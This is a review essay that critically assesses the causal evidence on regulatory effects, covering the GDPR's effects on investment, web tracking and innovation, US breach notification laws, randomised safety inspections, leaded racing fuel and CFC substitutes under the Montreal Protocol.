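European venture investment can fall behind American investment without declining. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill*, a trade-press summary of the published study, describes European deals as flat from 2017 to 2018 while deals in the United States and elsewhere grew by 50%. Those figures alone would put Europe a third below the level it would have reached by growing at the same rate. That shortfall is an effect of the GDPR only if European deals would have grown that fast without it.

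The researchers respond mainly with a second comparison group, made up mostly of deals in Australia, Canada, China, Israel, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea, which gives a similar result. This makes a purely American cause less likely, but it doesn't address causes specific to Europe, of which Brexit is an obvious one. Britain, Europe's largest venture market, spent 2018 and 2019 negotiating its exit from the EU. The researchers reasonably count Britain as regulated because the GDPR still bound it, but any effect of Brexit fears on investment would then be counted as an effect of the GDPR.

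The check on earlier trends is also incomplete. The formal test in the 2025 paper covers only the months before April 2016. For the next two years, the paper reports a single average gap, which is close to zero. That is reassuring, but the average could be close to zero even if a gap was already opening by early 2018.

Jia, Jin and Wagman acknowledged in 2018 that money moving from Europe to America would make their estimate too large. In the digest's chart, purely American groups of investors made about 200 deals a month in American ventures in 2014 and about 350 after GDPR, while their deals in European ventures fell from about 80 a month to 50. The researchers estimate that GDPR reduced the European deals by 19%, or about 12 a month. As a rough check, if all 12 had gone to American start-ups, they would have added less than 4% to the American total, and the true European loss would still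 be about 16%. Displacement is therefore a modest problem for this estimate. A much bigger problem arises if, without GDPR, European ventures would not have shared in America's growth of 150 deals a month.

There is also some evidence of the opposite spillover, which would make the estimate too small. Johnson cites Kircher and Foerderer, who found that venture deals for American app start-ups fell slightly after the GDPR relative to deals for American start-ups selling software to businesses.

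Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) have since revised the paper, under the same title, to deal with some of these objections. They now use a triple difference, which takes the change in data-heavy European industries minus the change in other European industries, then subtracts the same quantity for the United States. This largely cancels out shocks to all European start-ups, such as Brexit, and general American booms. Rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2% in the exposed industries.

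This is the best estimate of the series, but it does not control for a boom confined to data-heavy American industries, and there probably was one. Martin and von Grafenstein, writing about a different study, point out that American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated. The GDPR may have caused some of that divergence but is unlikely to have caused most of it. If the law also deterred investment in the less exposed industries, however, the triple difference understates the total loss.

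Differences within Europe also suggest that the law had an effect. According to Johnson, several teams, including this one, found larger effects in countries where firms had described their data regulator as strict in a 2008 survey. Germany and Sweden ranked as the strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece as the most lenient. The result holds after adjusting for national income, and an American boom would not produce it. The GDPR probably put off some American investors for a year or two, but it is much less certain whether it reduced their deals in Europe by a fifth or a twentieth.

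The papers disclose their funding. Wagman thanked Data Catalyst, an American policy institute, in 2018, and both Wagman and Jia thanked it in 2025. The institute promoted the results in a press release, *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, in which its head of research praised them as showing "the unintended consequences of government restriction on the global flow of data". This doesn't make the estimates wrong, and the team has been open about the estimates' main weakness. But nearly all the evidence on venture funding comes from the same few authors, working in overlapping teams, so a re-estimate by someone else would be very useful.

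### Websites and the visitors who vanished

Aridor, Che, Nelson and Salz studied a firm that collects search data from travel websites around the world and uses them to predict who will buy. They compared European travel sites, which the GDPR covers, with sites in other northern countries, which have similar holiday seasons. Travel companies run a separate site for each country, so it is fairly clear which ones must comply. After the GDPR, the firm lost about 12.5% of the visitor identifiers it had been receiving, but the remaining visitors had longer search histories.

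Part of the explanation is that some cautious people were already clearing their cookies. Suppose eight ordinary visitors make five searches each, and a ninth makes five searches and clears their cookies after every one. The firm records 13 visitors who make about 3.5 searches each. Once the ninth person can refuse tracking and does, the firm records eight visitors who make five searches each. The count has fallen by 38% although only one person in nine has left the data, and the average visitor looks more active although nobody searches more than before. The firm loses revenue because it can't sell to people it can't observe, but it may get better at predicting what the rest will do.

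Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside vendors whose code websites load to sell advertising, measure traffic or add features. They scanned websites as a user in France would see them, before and after May 2018. They had no comparison group, and assumed the change was too sudden to have another cause. Vendor use fell by about 15% straight away, and use of advertising vendors fell by about 24%. Websites chose to drop small vendors more often than large ones, so concentration among the remaining vendors rose by about 17%. Johnson and his co-authors found no sign that large vendors gained because people consent more readily to names they know, as economists had expected. The simplest explanation is that few sites showed visitors the list of vendors prominently.

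Foreign sites with few European visitors cut back on vendors more than sites that mainly served Europeans. The researchers attribute this to the fines, which can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. A company with €1 billion in revenue, €10 million of it from Europe, risks a fine of up to €40 million, four times its European revenue. For a company that earns everything in Europe, the maximum fine is 4% of its European revenue.

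Peukert and co-authors scanned sites as an American user would see them, to find out whether GDPR also affected people it doesn't protect. The sites' use of third-party technology fell by 7.6% to 10.4%. The largest cuts were on European sites with a mainly European audience, which had apparently changed their systems for everyone. Sites outside the EU also cut back, but those with few European visitors did so very little. Studies that use these sites as a comparison group will slightly understate the law's effect.

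The rebound described earlier was incomplete for advertising vendors, whose use was still about 6% down at the end of 2018. A study of news and media sites by Lefrere and co-authors found that European visitors received about 87 third-party cookies (those that outside firms place in a visitor's browser) before the law, 32 just after it and 58 later. The sites produced as much new content as before. But a rebound doesn't prove that the law stopped working. Tracking was growing everywhere, and without a comparison group, that growth could mask a lasting effect of the law. Johnson and co-authors therefore rely only on the first weeks after the law took effect.

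It is harder to tell whether the law reduced the real number of visitors to websites. The Adobe study described earlier found a drop of about 12% in recorded visits and sales. It estimates that real losses were at least 0.5%, because visits from emails and display advertisements fell more than visits from people who went straight to the site. Other teams estimated losses of 5% to 10%, or 15% by 2019, while Lefrere and co-authors found traffic almost stable. The larger estimates rely on commercial traffic data, some of which comes from websites' own records and leaves out people who refused tracking, so some of the estimated losses are probably visitors who still came but were no longer counted.

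### Cloud storage, new products and drug trials

European firms' use of cloud computing also fell relative to American firms'. In *Data Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used seven years of records from Microsoft's cloud service and found that European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than similar American customers. From the change in the mix of storage and processing, they calculated that the GDPR had raised the cost of data to firms by about 20%.

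Martin and von Grafenstein reject this as evidence about the GDPR. European firms' use of the cloud roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, though it grew more slowly than American firms' use. The gap was widest among manufacturers, at 40% for storage, and much smaller among software and service firms, which handle far more personal data. The 20% figure rests on the assumption that the law makes storage more expensive relative to computing, but the GDPR regulates any processing of personal data, including computing. Martin and von Grafenstein think the American AI boom explains much of the gap.

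Their objection to the 20% figure is convincing. Their alternative explanation is weaker, because a boom in AI should raise demand for computing at least as much as for storage, but the gap is larger for storage. It is also puzzling that the effect is strongest among manufacturers, for whom personal data matter least. Manufacturers may have had the most careless habits to correct, since firms used to handling sensitive data already had systems for it. Even so, this pattern should lower confidence that the GDPR caused all of the effect.

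Blind, Niebel and Rammer studied innovation itself, using a yearly survey of German firms from 2011 to 2020. The GDPR applies to every German firm, so they compared firms that reported being affected by it with firms that did not. In the 2018 survey, 35.0% of firms said data protection rules hampered their innovation and 4.7% said the rules helped. But total innovation did not fall. Sales of products new to the firm but not to its market rose by 1.8%, and sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%.

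The law may have forced firms to organize their data and thereby shown them improvements they could make. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms altered old products to comply with the GDPR and the survey counted these changes as innovations. This would explain why even firms that called the law an obstacle reported more such innovations. The design is also weakened because firms sorted themselves into the two groups. A firm whose big project had failed for other reasons might be quicker to blame the GDPR, and that alone would produce some of the fall in radical innovation.

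Researchers can avoid both self-sorting and the transatlantic comparison by ranking firms according to how much European business they had before the law. Frey and Presidente (2024) do this for firms worldwide in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, using each industry's sales to the EU. Johnson reports that in an earlier version, which covered almost 700,000 firms in 61 countries, profits and sales fell more where exposure to the EU was greater. An unrelated slump in European demand would also hit the most exposed firms hardest, so the design reduces the problem of European shocks but does not remove it.

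Kang and Kao's *Data Privacy Regulation and Innovation* (2025) examines the GDPR's effect on drug companies. Firms that had relied more on European trial sites started fewer trials, enrolled fewer patients and formed fewer new partnerships, while their work with existing partners rose slightly. The fall in new partnerships is the most persuasive finding, because the GDPR makes it harder to share patient data with an unfamiliar partner. Marginal Revolution's blog post *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025) reprints the paper's abstract.

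*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (2025), from the Finnish research institute ETLA, estimates that research spending at pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms falls by about 39% four years after a privacy law takes effect. Smaller firms and firms without foreign branches cut more. For the GDPR, the fourth year is 2022, by which time the pandemic had sharply changed drug firms' budgets. A 39% cut by some of the world's biggest research spenders would also be a very large response to rules that affect only part of their work, so the estimate probably includes substantial effects from causes other than the law.

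Extending a past trend can lead researchers to attribute changes to a law when they had other causes. Yom-Tov and Ofran fitted a straight line to the number of clinical trials from 2011 to May 2018, extended it to July 2021 and attributed the shortfall to data protection laws. Martin and von Grafenstein object that the paper does not allow for Covid. They add that trials levelled off in the EU but fell in countries that only had data agreements with it.

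### What people gained in privacy

Johnson complains that researchers have measured the GDPR's side effects much more carefully than its intended effects. Some of the evidence bears on both. If the GDPR caused even part of the gap in cloud storage, European firms held less data than they otherwise would have. That counts as a loss in a study of productivity, but it is also the intended result of a law that tells firms to collect no more data than they need. The fall in cookies on news sites from 87 to 58 is similarly a loss to advertisers and a gain to readers. Estimates of the share of people who refuse online tracking range from about 5% to 15%, and these people now have a choice that used to require technical workarounds.

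Presthus and Sørum surveyed Norwegian university students each year from 2018 to 2020 and found no rise in their awareness of privacy or their sense of control over their data. Sørum and Presthus also asked 15 firms for the personal data they held. Almost all answered quickly, but their answers fell short of what the GDPR requires. Few people use their right to move their data from one company to another. Breach reports are also a poor measure of safety, because the GDPR changed who must report.

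Only one study in Johnson's review estimates the GDPR's benefits in money. Before the law applied, Sobolewski and Paliński asked Polish students to choose between hypothetical services with different privacy rights and prices. The students' answers implied that four of the GDPR's rights were worth €6.50 a month, or €78 a year, to each person. That is well above the $28.74 a year that the app study estimated each user would lose from missing apps. Neither estimate is strong evidence. The students were not spending real money, and people often pay less for privacy than they say they would. But adding up the costs from such studies while counting the benefits as zero requires a stronger assumption than using either estimate.

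Godinho de Matos and Adjerid ran a randomised experiment with a large European telecommunications company that needed fresh consent from its customers. The company emailed some customers straight away and others later, so the second group served as a comparison group without the need to assume parallel trends. The share of customers who allowed some use of their data rose from 57% to 72%, and sales to them rose too. But only 4.7% agreed to share their location and 3.5% to let the company pass data to others. The experiment measures the effect of asking again at one well-known company, not the effect of the whole law. The results do suggest that, if asked clearly, people would refuse much of the tracking that returned to the web in late 2018.

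Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg also used stricter enforcement as a test. They repeated their scans around the French data regulator's April 2021 deadline for websites to make their consent requests compliant, and around a change to the advertising industry's consent system in late 2020. Both times, websites again dropped vendors and the market again became more concentrated. This makes it much less likely that the May 2018 pattern was a coincidence. It also suggests that the privacy gain and the harm to small vendors occur together, and that both depend on whether firms expect a regulator to act.

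## Breach notification laws and randomly assigned safety inspections

Most studies of the GDPR measure its costs to firms, and few measure the harm that legislators wanted it to prevent. American researchers have directly measured identity theft, which states have tried to reduce by making firms disclose data breaches, and workplace injuries, which regulators try to reduce through inspections. The breach laws took effect in different years in different states, so researchers can compare states, but they have to assume that identity theft would have followed parallel trends without the laws. California picked some of the workplaces it inspected at random, which makes the parallel-trends assumption much safer for studies of those inspections.

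### Identity theft and the state disclosure laws

California's breach notification law, the first in the country, took effect in 2003. Another 44 states had followed by the end of 2009, and every state had one by 2018. The laws require an organization that loses personal data, such as card numbers, to tell the people affected. Legislators hoped that people who were warned would cancel cards or freeze their credit records, and that firms would protect data better to avoid the embarrassment.

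Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. They counted the people in each state who complained of identity theft to the US Federal Trade Commission in each half-year from 2002 to 2009. They ran a two-way fixed effects regression on these counts, adjusting for income, unemployment, population, related credit laws and complaints about other kinds of fraud. Their working paper estimate was a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

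The estimate would be misleading if states had passed the laws in response to rising identity theft, but Romanosky and colleagues found that states with high rates of identity theft did not adopt the laws earlier or faster than other states. The time between a bill's filing and the law taking effect ranged from under three months to two and a half years. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and the quirks of a departing senator. If chance played even half as large a role in the timing of other states' laws, the laws come fairly close to a natural experiment.

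The result is more fragile than the confidence interval suggests. In an earlier version with data up to 2007, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) found no statistically significant effect. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, gives the reduction as about 2%. In the later working paper, the estimate was 4.1% and only weakly significant when the outcome was complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of complaints. Nearly all of the reduction came from the more urban states, where it was about 10%, compared with under 1% elsewhere. This may be because breaches do more damage in cities, but anything else that slowed identity theft in urban states after 2005 would produce the same pattern.

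The size of the effect is also surprising. The abstract describes a fall in identity theft "caused by data breaches", but the regression used all complaints, whatever the cause. Breaches at firms account for at most about 35% of the identity thefts whose cause is known. If the laws affected only those thefts, a 6.1% fall in the total means thefts from breaches fell by about 17% (0.061 ÷ 0.35), and by more if the true share is smaller. Yet people did little in response to the warnings. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint took the free credit monitoring, and in one survey 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. Either firms improved their security a good deal, or something else explains part of the fall.

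### Newer methods and more years

Romanosky and colleagues found some signs that the effect lasted only about a year. If it did fade, their regression probably exaggerated it by making forbidden comparisons between new adopters, where complaints were falling, and earlier adopters, where complaints would have been climbing back to normal.

Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, avoided this problem with a version of synthetic control designed for staggered adoption, which balances matching each adopting state against matching their average. With FTC data from 2000 to 2020, Kesari estimated that a basic notification law reduced complaints by 5.55%, close to the older figure. Some additional provisions seemed to reduce complaints more. Requiring firms to notify a state regulator reduced them by 9.58%, and requiring disclosure when thieves take encrypted data along with the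 key reduced them by 11.46%. Requiring firms to disclose even the breaches they consider harmless increased complaints by 4.91%.

The estimates for single provisions are probably too unstable to use in drafting a law. Kesari's summary gives no margins of error, and a state may adopt several provisions at once, in which case the estimate for each includes the effects of the others. Kesari also reports that an earlier study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Leigh Maniff, with data up to 2015, found opposite signs for three provisions: the exception for harmless breaches, the encryption rule and the deadline for sending notices.

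Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, concluded that the laws had done little in the long run. They reproduced the early result, with a fall of about 5% between 2005 and 2010, but when they extended the data to 2019, the fall shrank to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no lasting effect using the Callaway and Sant'Anna method.

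Their estimates don't quite show that. The 95% interval around the 3% estimate runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 2%, so it includes the original estimate of a 5.7% fall. Their year-by-year estimates grow from about 3% one year after a law to 7% after four years and 9% after ten, but the uncertainty grows much faster, as one would expect when the comparison group is disappearing. Only five states (Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Mexico and South Dakota) had no law at the end of 2009, and any long-run estimate depends heavily on them.

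The studies also disagree about when states adopted their laws. Romanosky and colleagues date the first laws in Florida and Texas to 2005, while Vaaler and Greenwood date Florida's to 2014 and Texas's to 2009. Their dates for Connecticut and Vermont show similar gaps. The later dates probably belong to revised versions of the statutes. If so, Vaaler and Greenwood treated about nine years of Florida's data as unregulated when firms there were already sending notices, which would tend to push their estimate toward zero. Kesari also calls Texas and Florida late adopters, so both newer studies may have this flaw. Together, the three studies suggest that complaints fell by a few percent in the first years after a law, but they provide very little evidence about later years.

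### When a disclosure law changes the count

Romanosky and colleagues chose not to judge breach disclosure laws by breach counts, because these laws tend to raise the number of recorded breaches whatever happens to the true number.

Vaaler and Greenwood used breach data from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that compiles reports of breaches. Between 2005 and 2019, 14 states began publishing their own breach records, which made breaches in those states easier to find. Vaaler and Greenwood therefore repeated the analysis on health-care breaches, for which the records come largely from a federal source, and again without the records from state attorneys general. Neither version showed a significant effect.

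A state's breach notification law protects its own residents, wherever the firm that lost their data is based, but the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse sometimes assigns all the lost records to the firm's home state. If it did so for the breach at Equifax, a credit agency based in Georgia, the records of 147 million Americans would count against Georgia's law.

Vaaler and Greenwood's results do not rule out large effects in either direction on the number of breaches, although they call the results "precisely estimated nulls", meaning precise enough to rule out any effect that matters. Their 95% interval for the number of breaches runs from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%. For the number of records exposed, they treat any change smaller than 36% of a standard deviation as negligible. Records vary so much between states and years that a fall of about 80% would count as negligible.

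Complaints about identity theft are a better outcome, but a disclosure law can change them in two ways:

complaints = number of thefts × share of victims who complain

In 2005, an estimated 8.9 million Americans were victims of identity theft, and about 248,000, under 3%, complained to the FTC. Suppose that a law cuts thefts in a state from 100,000 to 90,000, and that the warning letters raise the share of victims who complain from 2.8% to 3.2%. Complaints then rise from 2,800 to 2,880, and the law appears to have slightly increased theft. Complaints can also fall without any fall in theft, for example if a breached firm offers a free helpline and victims call that instead of the FTC.

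Romanosky and colleagues call the first problem "awareness bias". They tried to control for it by counting mentions of identity theft in two newspapers per state, and their estimate held up. But newspaper coverage is a poor proxy for the effect of a personal letter saying that a thief may have your card number.

The one increase in complaints that Kesari finds fits this explanation well. When a state makes firms disclose harmless breaches, firms send more letters, and more people then check their accounts and complain. Kesari thinks this unlikely because basic notification laws also lead firms to send letters and did not raise complaints. That argument is weak, since a basic law could have made victims more likely to complain while reducing thefts enough to keep total complaints from rising. Kesari prefers the explanation that firms end up with better security when they can avoid disclosure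 by investigating a breach. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

Vaaler and Greenwood's results hint at the same thing. In one of their tests, fraud complaints to the FTC rose by about 19% after a state passed a breach law. A notification law is unlikely to cause more fraud but could easily cause more complaints. Another test on the same data found no change, so this is weak evidence.

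Household surveys would help because they also reach victims who never complained to anyone. To compare states, the survey would need a large sample in each one, starting before the laws took effect. The GDPR's breach rules create the same difficulty, and so will laws that require AI developers to report safety incidents.

Researchers can also avoid the complaint data by testing whether customers punish a firm that reveals a breach, which is one step in the argument for the laws. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores, after hackers stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. Its rival Lowe's could not serve as a comparison group, because customers who left Home Depot would have gone there. They instead compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did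 not, reasoning that only customers with an alternative nearby could easily leave.

In the weeks after the news broke, sales at the two groups of stores changed by the same amount. Hydari and colleagues infer that the main mechanism behind the laws may not work. But the sales data are noisy enough to hide a relative fall of about 16%. The number of visits is a better measure, and a relative fall of more than about 5% is unlikely. The journalist Brian Krebs made the breach public, so the study shows how customers reacted to bad news about one chain, not what a notification law did.

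### Inspections by lottery

The effect of a safety inspection is usually hard to measure because inspectors choose where to go. They often visit after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces are more dangerous than others, and simply comparing the two groups makes inspections look harmful. Comparing a workplace with its own past makes inspections look more effective than they are. Suppose a factory averages 10 injuries a year, has 16 in a bad year and is inspected as a result. It will probably have about 10 the next year whether or not the inspector comes, but in a before-and-after study the drop of six would be counted as an effect of the visit.

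California's Division of Occupational Safety and Health chooses some of its inspections at random from a list of eligible workplaces. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, they again used difference-in-differences, comparing the changes in the two groups over time. Here, though, there is good reason to believe in parallel trends, because the inspections were assigned at random.

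In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the comparison group and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injured employees' treatment and lost wages. The researchers found no effect on the firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

HealthDay reported that the study's injury data came from the workers' compensation system. An inspection can change how carefully a firm keeps its own injury records, a problem that also affects breach counts. Compensation claims are less affected, because an injured worker has a reason to file one whatever the firm records. Inspected employers could still discourage claims, but the results don't fit that explanation. Small claims would be the easiest to discourage, and losing them would raise the average cost of the rest. Instead, the average cost per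 injury fell by about a fifth (0.74 ÷ 0.91 = 0.81). The 26% fall in costs is probably less certain than the 9% fall in injuries, because a few severe injuries can make up much of the total cost.

"No detectable job loss" is a weaker finding than "no job loss". Suppose the change in employment has a standard deviation of 30% across workplaces. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 409 is then 30% × √(2/409), or about 2.1%, and a study of this size would detect a true job loss of 4% only about half the time. The study is good evidence against the claim that inspections ruin firms, but much weaker evidence that they cause no job loss.

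The same three researchers later studied inspections by the federal safety agency, OSHA. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, describes the project as a large randomized trial of a programme aimed at the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, which have injury rates two to four times the national average. Random assignment is especially valuable there because some workplaces chosen for their high injury rates have just had an unusually bad year and would improve even without an inspection.

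### The effect of a visit and the effect of a law

The California study measures the effect of an inspection, but it provides much less evidence about the effect of having safety laws. All 818 workplaces were subject to the same rules, and any of them could have expected an inspector. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones therefore cancels out any effect that the rules and the threat of a visit had on safety.

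Suppose that uninspected workplaces have 10 injuries per 100 workers and inspected ones have 9.1. The study would find that inspections reduce injuries by 9%, whatever the injury rate would be without a safety law. If that rate were 20 per 100 workers, the law and its inspections together would prevent more than half of the injuries at inspected workplaces. If it were 10, the law would reduce injuries only at workplaces that are inspected.

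The cost findings have the same limit. A firm that had already paid for the machine guards and training that the law requires would lose little from a visit, even if the requirements themselves had cost it a lot. The study was not designed to test whether safety regulation destroys jobs, so it doesn't support politicians on either side of that argument. It is much more useful to an agency deciding whether to hire more inspectors.

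Regulators could run a similar experiment on breach laws by auditing randomly chosen firms for undisclosed breaches. That would show whether audits make firms more honest or more careful, but not how much identity theft there would be if firms had no duty to notify anyone. Answering that requires data from places without such a law, and every American state has had one since 2018.

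## Chemical rules: leaded racing fuel, ozone-depleting substances and REACH

Chemical laws often exempt some products or uses, which can give researchers the unregulated comparison group that studies of breach notification laws now lack. Leaded racing fuel in the United States is the best example. The evidence is less complete for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and most limited for REACH, the EU's main chemicals law.

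### Leaded fuel at the racetrack

The United States began cutting the lead in gasoline in the 1970s and banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. It is hard to tell how many lives this saved, because other pollutants declined at the same time. From 1975, carmakers had to fit new cars with emission controls such as catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so drivers of new cars had to buy unleaded fuel, but the converters also removed carbon monoxide and other harmful gases. A before-and-after study therefore can't separate the effect of lead from the effects of the other pollutants.

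Car racing was exempt from the ban, and race cars have no catalytic converters. In 2007 the stock-car racing organizations NASCAR and ARCA switched their national series to unleaded fuel but kept racing at the same tracks and at roughly the same times of year. In *The social cost of leaded gasoline*, Hollingsworth and Rudik (2019) used the switch to compare counties that host races with counties that don't. Wind carries lead into neighboring counties, so they put those counties in a separate group to keep this spillover out of the comparison group.

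Leaded fuel is still legal in racing, although *Removing lead from auto racing* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, says it was legal only until 2007. NASCAR itself decided to switch to unleaded fuel, after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had pressed it to do so since at least 1998. The timing of the switch was probably unrelated to health in the race counties, as a natural experiment requires. But because no law changed, the study measures the harm that the exemption allowed, not the effect of passing a law.

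Hollingsworth and Rudik studied how leaded racing fuel affected lead in the air, lead in children's blood and deaths among older people. They estimated that each 100,000 miles raced on leaded fuel raised airborne lead within 50 miles by 14% over the following week. The effect was 3% at 50 to 75 miles and about zero beyond that. Races on unleaded fuel had no effect, and neither did baseball games or IndyCar races, whose cars have not used lead additives since 1964. These placebo tests make it unlikely that the lead came from spectators' cars or old dust.

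The 14% figure is probably too low. The regression uses the inverse hyperbolic sine, which can handle zeros and behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but barely changes small ones. The lead readings average only 0.14 micrograms per cubic metre, so the coefficient of 0.13 means a rise of about 0.13 micrograms, which nearly doubles the average. Actual rises were at most about 40%, because the coefficient is for more leaded miles than the 41,000 driven in the busiest week near any monitor. That fits the raw data, in which readings rose by over 20% in the week after a race.

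The blood data come from state testing programmes. While races used leaded fuel, the share of tested children with high blood lead (at least 10 micrograms per decilitre) was about 17% higher in race counties than it would otherwise have been. The estimate for neighbouring counties was 6% and not statistically significant. Before 2007 the rate in race counties was about two percentage points above the rate elsewhere, and the gap closed as soon as the fuel changed. However, the data begin in 2005, which leaves only two years before the change to check for parallel trends, and the programmes targeted children in high-risk areas.

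The mortality data go back to 1999. Death rates among people aged 65 and over were almost identical in race counties and comparison counties until 2007, when the rate in race counties fell below the rate in comparison counties. Hollingsworth and Rudik estimate that leaded races raised the rate by 1.7% in race counties and by 0.8% in neighbouring ones. That comes to 32,000 premature deaths from 1999 to 2006, or 4,000 a year. They value each death at $550,000, for a total of $2.2 billion a year. The races emitted two million grams of lead a year, so the cost comes to $1,100 a gram.

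### How far to trust the death estimates

Hollingsworth and Rudik ran placebo tests on diabetes and "deaths of despair" (deaths from drugs, suicide and liver disease), which lead should not affect. The main text reports no effect on either, but the appendix puts deaths of despair about 9% higher in race counties in the leaded years, with a standard error of 4.5 points, which just passes the usual test for significance. Such deaths are rare, so they account for only about 4 of the 83 extra deaths per 100,000 older people. But the result suggests that race counties were changing in other ways too. The rate of deaths of despair in these counties fell steadily from 2000 to 2011, with no break in 2007.

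If leaded racing fuel raised mortality, counties with more leaded racing should have had more deaths. When the regression uses miles raced instead of a yes-or-no variable, the estimated rise is 2.5% per 100,000 miles with a standard error of 2.3 points, so the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. Races produced about half a percent of American lead emissions. If all lead emissions were as deadly per gram as the estimate implies for racing, they would kill about 800,000 older people a year. An earlier study that Hollingsworth and Rudik cite linked about 400,000 deaths a year to lead exposure of all kinds. Lead from a racetrack may do more harm than lead from a remote smelter, but $1,100 a gram can't be a fair estimate of the harm from lead in general.

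The recession that began soon after the switch is a less serious worry. It could have affected race counties differently, but then the gap in death rates should have closed when the economy recovered, and it did not.

The dollar figures also contain errors. The paper says that it reduces the 13 years of life lost per death by 31%, to allow for people who would have died soon anyway. At $140,000 a year, that gives about $1.26 million a death. The $550,000 figure fits a reduction *to* 31% instead. The paper also puts the loss of future earnings at $1,789 per child in a race county, by treating a 17% higher rate of high blood lead as a 17% chance that any given child has it. With the two-percentage-point gap in the raw data, the same calculation gives about $210. *A Thousand Cuts* (Hollingsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same fuel switch, measured school performance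 directly and put the loss at $5,200 of future income for the average exposed pupil.

There is therefore very good evidence that leaded races put lead in the air, fairly good evidence that children absorbed it, and suggestive evidence that older people died of it. Switching to unleaded fuel seems to have done the sport little harm. NASCAR's first partner gave up looking for a suitable unleaded fuel in 2003, but after the switch the cars were about as fast as before.

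### Substitutes for CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, cheap chemicals that industry used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs break down the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed rich countries to halving their CFC use by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban. Within a decade, production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%.

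People still disagree about whether the Montreal Protocol caused the search for substitutes or succeeded because companies already had them. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 possible substitutes. The study compared these with counts for chemicals from a list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but are unrelated to ozone depletion.

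After the treaty, each substitute gained about 21 more patents a year than the comparison chemicals, nearly a 400% increase on the earlier average of 5.4. The increase for articles was over 500%. These figures count some documents several times, because 40% of the patents name more than one of the chemicals. When Dugoua counted each document once and used a synthetic control, the increases fell to 135% for patents and 177% for articles, which are safer figures to quote.

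Dugoua built the first comparison group from the 28 pollutants whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes. Those trends look parallel partly because of how the group was chosen, so they are weak evidence that the comparison is sound. The evidence for the synthetic control is stronger, because when Dugoua refitted it using only the first part of the pre-1987 period, it predicted the rest of that period well.

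Monthly patent applications for substitutes rose gradually after September 1987. A burst in the first few months would have suggested that companies had developed substitutes in secret and patented them only once the treaty created a market. Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and Allied, the two most active firms, did apply for some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on a few technologies. But most of the work came later, and 87% of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never patented one before.

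Public alarm could also have caused the rise in patents. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 and traced it to CFCs in March 1988. But patents also rose for substitutes used only in industrial products that consumers never see, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation. Even without a treaty, governments might each have banned CFCs on their own after the 1988 findings, and inventors would then have looked for substitutes. Dugoua assumes that countries would have taken only limited action alone, which is plausible, since American industry had blocked a wider EPA proposal in 1980. The estimate also covers everything that followed from the treaty, including the amendments and national laws, so it isn't the effect of the 1987 text alone.

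### Redirected innovation and the Porter hypothesis

Dugoua's results show that inventors turned to CFC substitutes, but not that they invented more in total. Suppose a chemical company files 100 patents a year, five of them on substitutes. After the treaty, it moves some chemists from paints to refrigerants and files 20 patents on substitutes and 80 on everything else. Its patents on substitutes have quadrupled, although it still files 100 patents a year.

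If the abandoned work had been on the comparison chemicals, the estimate would also be too large, because the comparison group would have shrunk. Dugoua found that 75% of the organizations with patents on substitutes had never patented anything on the main comparison chemicals, which makes this bias fairly unlikely. But this finding doesn't cover the paints. Measuring the treaty's effect on total innovation would require data on the companies' whole research output and an estimate of what that output would have been without the treaty.

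A patent can also mention a substitute without helping to develop it. The most cited patent in the sample covers an asthma spray that contains HFC-134a, one of the 14 substitutes. A few years earlier, a similar patent might have named a CFC instead and would not have added to the count. Dugoua's results hold when patents that name a substitute more often get more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

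The difference between redirected and additional innovation is central to the Porter hypothesis, which the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in 1995. They argued that well-designed environmental rules can spur innovation that offsets, and sometimes more than offsets, the cost of complying. Economists usually separate a weak version, in which rules lead firms to innovate in order to comply, from a strong version, in which firms end up better off than they would have been without the rules.

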